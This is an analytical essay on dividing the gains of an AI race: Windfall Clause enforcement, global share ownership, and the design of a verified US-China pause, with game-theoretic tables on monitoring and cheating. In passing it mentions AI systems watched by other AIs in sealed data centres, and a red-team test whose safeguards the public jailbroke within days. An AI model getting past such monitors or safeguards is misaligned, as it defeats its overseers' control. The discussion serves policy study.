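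The AI-race experiment gives an idea of how much sharing it might take to deter real people from unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recommends making safe development viable under competitive pressure, and guaranteeing the loser a share is one way to do that. In the nine-round example discussed earlier, the winner would have to give the loser about 44 of the 100 prize units before a single Unsafe choice stopped being worthwhile. Donations to charity would presumably have to be larger, unless the loser cared about the charity as much as about its own winnings.

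### Whether the winner would pay

The race model ends when somebody wins, but the hardest part of the promise is enforcing it afterwards. A company that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find loopholes, defeat lawsuits, or bribe and threaten the people meant to enforce the contract. Successful alignment makes enforcement harder in one way, because the winner would have a capable AI that does what it is told, including legal work.

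A well-drafted contract is the simplest safeguard. It can cover subsidiaries, make the company pay the other side's legal fees, and give the people who distribute the money access to any AI that would help the company in court. The 1 per cent slice helps too, since a company that has already made small payments can't easily argue that it never meant to be bound.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike doubted that any contract would be strong enough. In a 2020 critique reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he wrote that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion trying to escape. That figure is too high, because under the illustrative schedule such a company would owe only about $1.7 trillion a year in the 2060 economy. That is still 170,000 times the $10 million that Leike considered an extravagant budget for drafting the clause. He doubted that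 courts had ever handled a case in which one side outspent the other by much more than 1,000 to 1. One reader replied that extra lawyers eventually stop helping and that the judge and the evidence matter more. That is probably true of a single lawsuit, but the company could also lobby to change the law.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, describes a more ordinary weakness in the clause under English law. A company close to a windfall could sell its technology to a buyer acting in good faith. Judges might then treat the lost donations as too speculative to compensate, so breaking the contract could be cheaper than keeping it. The post suggests promising a unique class of shares instead of money, because an English court is more likely to order a company to hand over something nobody can buy elsewhere.

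Another advantage of shares is that people can own them before anyone has won. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and that investors everywhere, including rival governments, be able to buy shares in them. Rich and powerful people in many countries would then have a personal interest in protecting the owners' rights. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American company would profit from the company's success and might have some say in what it did.

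Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts a national project at about 0.96 and global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Share ownership would still be extremely unequal, and poor countries would have very little influence per person. He calls the proposal "basically the status quo" because several leading developers already have outside shareholders.

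The obvious objection is that a government could seize the company. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that would let a large enough group of countries shut the computers down if the host broke its word. Critics quoted in *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* doubt that even the United States can credibly promise to leave such a company alone. Bostrom replies that foreigners still buy American bonds, which shows that investors trust the country to respect financial commitments. But a government has much more to gain by seizing a superintelligence than by defaulting on a bond, and it would be reluctant to give its rivals an off switch. The writer Wei Dai also objects that the plan rewards the people who made the world more dangerous by building AGI early. Bostrom answers that his model allows higher taxes, though not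 taxes of nearly 100 per cent.

Taxing the winner would avoid the need for a promise. Amodei has suggested paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). That might work well for Americans, but a rival country would get little from it because governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. A tax would therefore do less than a global pledge to calm an international race.

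Developers could also build the promise into the AI. A reader of Leike's critique said it had helped inspire their thinking on "law-following AI", systems that obey the law even when their owners would prefer otherwise. Such a system might refuse to help its owner break a contract, or might carry out the division itself. Nobody could rely on this safeguard until developers learned from alignment research how to give an AI lasting commitments, so this is one way progress on alignment could make a settlement easier.

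An owner who can train a promise into an AI system can probably train it out again, or build a successor without it. Each party can say before the race ends that its AI will share the gains, but neither has much reason to believe the other. To trust these promises, they would need to inspect each other's systems and any successors, which is hard between companies and harder between hostile governments. They might also train their AIs to keep incompatible promises, each requiring a division that the other side rejects.

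None of these safeguards would bind a winner that no longer needed courts, investors or trading partners. They are more useful if power shifts gradually, because a company that still depends on others for years can make payments during that time and face consequences if it misses them.

### The case against settling too early

An early agreement could also be a bad one that nobody can change. It would reflect each party's bargaining power when it was signed, so those who were weak then might stay poor permanently. It could leave out parties that later became important. A pledge signed by the leading AI companies in 2020 would not have included Anthropic, founded in 2021, or xAI, founded in 2023.

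Moral views change as well. If European governments had divided up the future in 1750, they would probably have written slavery into the agreement, and people today may be making mistakes that are just as serious. The Future of Life Institute describes a possible "Windfall Trust" in which everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share. But Bostrom expects a future that may also contain digital minds, some of which might deserve moral consideration. This rule would exclude them before anyone had worked out whether they should be excluded.

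Supporters of early agreement can reply that the parties need not settle everything at once and could agree on a process for making later decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues, for example, suggest an independent body to judge whether a new global tax should replace the clause. Bostrom likewise intends open investment only for the period before superintelligence, and hopes that people will then have better advice on what should follow. However, a process isn't neutral, because whoever appoints the decision-makers has a lasting influence on what they decide.

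The parties could also guarantee a minimum share and leave the rest open. Suppose two evenly matched rivals with the square-root preferences from earlier promise only that the loser will get a tenth of the future. Each then expects a satisfaction of 0.63, compared with 0.50 if the winner takes everything and 0.71 if they split it equally. The small promise provides almost two thirds of the benefit of equal shares. As a winner emerges, the leader would also remain willing to sign it for longer than an equal split, up to an 86 per cent chance of winning. After the race, breaking the promise would raise the winner's satisfaction only from 0.95 to 1, compared with 0.71 to 1 if it had promised half.

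A tenth of the wealth might not satisfy a laggard that fears domination. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the Windfall Clause shares profits but leaves control of the technology with the winner. Such a laggard would also want some say in how the winner uses its AI. If the agreement can be revised, the winner could use that power to reduce what it owes. The parties could limit that risk by allowing changes to everything except the minimum share.

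## A verified pause between the United States and China, and what would end it

A pause between the United States and China would need both governments to agree. The most detailed plan for one is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a year-by-year scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving under joint limits until 2035, when it matches the best human experts. The two countries then pause for five years, set huge numbers of these expert systems to work on alignment, and restart in 2040.

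The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes the checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of those. Each country would keep its chips in data centres that the other's auditors could inspect, and both would raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and rate. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take a year or two to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, also concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

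Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, explains two other parts of the plan in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Companies would publish their research, including their alignment techniques, so that outsiders could check it and other countries could catch up. New data centres would be easy to destroy if the deal collapsed, because the rival would hold a kill switch or the centres would be in third countries. The project estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

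Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit the largest models had already passed, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

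Limits on computing power would not work for long on their own, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run too small to need approval could match one at the legal maximum within about four years. So the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Plan A instead relies on openness, and tries to steer companies away from algorithmic advances without banning the exchange of ideas.

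The draft's limits could last for decades. Scher and co-authors would lift them only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that the methods worked for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to carry development forward. Plan A would move faster because it expects any such deal to break down eventually. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Even so, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

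### Where official talks stand

The two governments are discussing something much more modest than a verified pause. On 16 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States was open to talking about "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Within days, the two sides had proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). By 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

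Two days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set basic safety rules but gives no details. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over chips as unresolved.

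Like the 1963 hotline, an alert system would require neither side to slow down. Scher and colleagues would start with such confidence-building measures and add the limits later, so the talks could be a first stage of their plan. But the hotline did not stop the arms race, and neither leader has endorsed a limit on training.

### Gan's test for a pause

If the two governments signed a pause, each would still be tempted to cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring would remove that temptation and whether both sides would pay for it. In his example, which uses numbers chosen for illustration, each country values survival at 1 and full control of AI at a further 4. Each expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

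| What the country does | What its rival does | Risk of catastrophe | Country's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and never responds | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Pauses and never responds | Advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, but gains more if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the rival restarts its own, and the country that cheated gains only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 per cent.

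The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on the response window, which is the time available to find a secret project. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has less left to learn from them as it gets closer. With a 12-month window, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating, so the pause passes Gan's test, which requires that this monitoring cost no more than either country gains.

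The test gets harder to pass as the pause goes on. Neither country's AI improves, but computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

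The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the gain would exceed the cost until month 31.8. If it were twice as expensive, the countries could not start the pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies had a similar limit on how long a rival could hide its progress.

Gan's test is lenient in one way, because it requires only that a country gain nothing on average by cheating. At a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if the two countries spent their entire gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start of the pause, his formula gives a cheat a 51 per cent chance of success, which is probably higher than governments would want.

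Gan's model may also underestimate Plan A, because it assumes that a cheating country could secretly use all of its growing stock of computing power. Plan A's auditors would watch 98.5 per cent of the chips. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would run at about 12 per cent of full speed and need about eight years to do one year's work. The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to become dangerous. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts this, because the pause would begin close to superintelligence and a hidden project could use everything other researchers published.

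Letting China catch up would create another difficulty. If the two countries are equal, a secret project immediately puts the cheat ahead, and the response window depends on how big a lead the cheat needs to dominate. The pause passes the test until month 12.4 if the cheat needs a 12-month lead, but never passes if six months is enough. Kill switches could help by stopping a cheat from using data centres built during the pause, provided they worked when the rival needed them.

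### Safety progress inside and outside the agreement

Alignment research can help a pause last if it makes the pause safer. Gan considers an agreement in which the follower promises to match the leader's safety research and inspectors check that it does. In a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third in his model of AI development. He applies the same cut to the payoff example, lowering the risk under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This makes cooperating more attractive and cheating less so, and the pause passes the test until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The improvement holds unless the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

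Gan assumes that matched research makes only the agreement safer, and that a country that cheats goes back to its old safety programme. But a country can't unlearn an alignment method, and it may be able to use it in a race. The next table shows how much this matters, using Gan's formulas with the price of monitoring unchanged.

| Change in the risk of catastrophe | Gain from cooperating | Chance of discovery needed | Response window needed |
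| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.50 | 32% | 6.9 months |
| Halved only under the agreement | 1.65 | 25% | 4.7 months |
| Halved everywhere | 1.05 | 50% | 17.8 months |

If alignment research halves the risk only under the agreement, the countries can keep the pause going with a shorter response window. If it halves every risk, they need a 17.8-month window but have at most 12 months, so no agreement is possible. Halving every risk raises the payoff for a mutual race from 1.0 to 1.6 and for successful cheating from 3.2 to 3.7, but raises the payoff for a mutual pause only from 2.5 to 2.65. Cutting every risk by about 30 per cent is enough to rule out the pause.

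Making the pause perfectly safe would not quite be enough for the countries to start one. If the risks outside the agreement halve and the risk under it falls to zero, they need 12.6 months, still slightly more than they have. Cheaper monitoring would help more. With every risk halved, cutting the price of monitoring by about a third would let them start a pause.

The United States and China would lose little without the agreement. Each expects a payoff of 1.64 at the start of the original pause, after paying for monitoring, and 1.60 in the safer race. But the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent in the safer race, compared with 10 per cent under the pause. Most of the people who would bear that extra risk live in countries that have no say in the decision.

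So the effect of safety progress depends on whether it can be used in a race. Some of Plan A's precautions would be hard to use in one. Under the plan, developers keep powerful AIs in sealed data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and take time to investigate anything suspicious. A country in a hurry would be tempted to skip these steps. But Plan A also requires companies to publish their alignment techniques, and a racing country could copy any that were quick and cheap. Keeping such techniques secret to preserve the agreement would be a bad gamble, because they would save lives if the agreement failed.

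When the danger is extreme, safety progress can help an agreement even if it makes racing safer. Gan repeats the test with the risks from his model of AI development, which are 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause and 80 per cent for a race. Restarting is then worth −0.2 to a country that catches its rival cheating, which is worse than doing nothing, and because the rival knows this, monitoring can't deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the threat to restart becomes believable, and the pause passes the test until month 10.4.

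If the estimated risk from a race is lower, at 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the first day. But the gain from cooperating is then so small that the pause passes the test only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In Gan's example, then, a race can be either too dangerous or too safe for an agreement.

### When the limits lift

Treaties rarely define what would count as success. In July 2026 Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that ends when its members reach a stated goal. The terms are mostly for members that want to leave early. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any member end it with two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan eventually did. Several others have an "extraordinary events" clause like the one the United States used to leave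 the ABM Treaty in 2002.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have needed to put up a large data centre. Finke includes the withdrawal option mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if none could.

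Plan A and the Scher draft would both end restraint once alignment succeeds. That makes sense if safety is the only concern, but it lifts the limits just when it matters most who wins, because the winner can then expect to control what it builds. Suppose alignment research has cut the risk of racing to 2 per cent in the worked example from the start. If the leader still has a 0.8 chance of winning when the limits lift, its expected payoff is 0.78 and the laggard's is 0.20. If the pause lasts long enough for the laggard to catch up, each side's expected payoff is 0.49.

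The leader therefore gains if experts declare alignment solved early, and the laggard gains if they do so late. Each government would have reason to appoint experts who favor its side, and the evidence may be ambiguous enough for those experts to disagree. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

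The default rule then determines which government gets its way. Finke's agreement has a fixed term, so a government that wants to race can refuse to extend it and wait for it to end. Plan A's pause is open-ended, so a government that wants more time can refuse to accept that alignment is solved. As fear fades, the fixed term therefore favours the party that expects to win the race, and the open-ended pause favours the party that is catching up.

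A government that no longer feared misalignment might also argue that the reason for the treaty had disappeared. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, sets strict conditions for that argument. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform.

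A breakthrough in alignment would probably fail this test. If the treaty names alignment as a condition for lifting its limits, the parties plainly foresaw the breakthrough. The breakthrough also would not change what the treaty requires, since a cap on training is the same obligation whether or not anyone is afraid. Finke thinks Article 62 is more likely to apply if an outside country gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Under Article 54, the parties can still end a treaty at any time if they all agree. The law therefore gives the country that is behind some protection if the leader wants to withdraw only because it is no longer afraid, but a court could not easily make a superpower stay in the treaty.

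### Terms that could outlast the fear

A fixed term is easy to check and gives both sides a way out of a bad agreement, but it doesn't give them a reason to renew. Companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race. A short term protects the leader against secret projects, because the leader will restart development before the follower can overtake it. In Gan's example, the term would have to be shorter than 12 months at first, and shorter than 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause. The countries would then have to renegotiate at least once a year, and each renewal would depend on how frightened they were at the time.

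Relaxing the limits in stages makes each decision less important. Finke suggests raising the cap on computing power in steps, and Plan A raises its ceiling on capability for both countries together. A government that has become more confident then gets some of what it wants without leaving the agreement, and the prospect of further steps gives it a reason to stay. The final step is harder because it leaves nothing to withhold from a country that breaks its word. A step that goes too far is also hard to reverse. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new systems.

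Shared safety research gives both countries a continuing benefit from the pause, but methods that a country can keep using after it leaves stop being a reason to stay. Joint testing, access to each other's systems and the work of foreign auditors would be better reasons, because a country loses them when it leaves. The two governments could publish the methods to make everyone safer and rely on the joint work to keep both countries in the agreement.

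None of these terms settles who gets what. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Plan A partly addresses division by limiting economic growth so that neither country can outgrow and crush the other, but it leaves the largest question, how to divide the resources of space, to an epilogue set after superintelligence exists.

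Gan's example suggests that agreeing earlier on how to divide control would also strengthen the pause. If the leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race, Gan assumes that a pause preserves this split. The follower then gains less from cooperating, and the pause passes the test only until month 2.9. If the two countries instead promise to share control equally after the pause, it passes until about month 17 under his formulas. The leader gives up part of its share but still expects 2.5 from the agreement, before monitoring costs, compared with 1.24 from a race.

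That calculation assumes that the countries believe the promise, but a winner might not keep it. The countries could reduce this problem by carrying out part of the division during the pause, for example by exchanging shares in AI companies or guaranteeing each other access to the best systems. The country that is behind would then have less to lose when experts declared alignment solved, and less reason to dispute their verdict.
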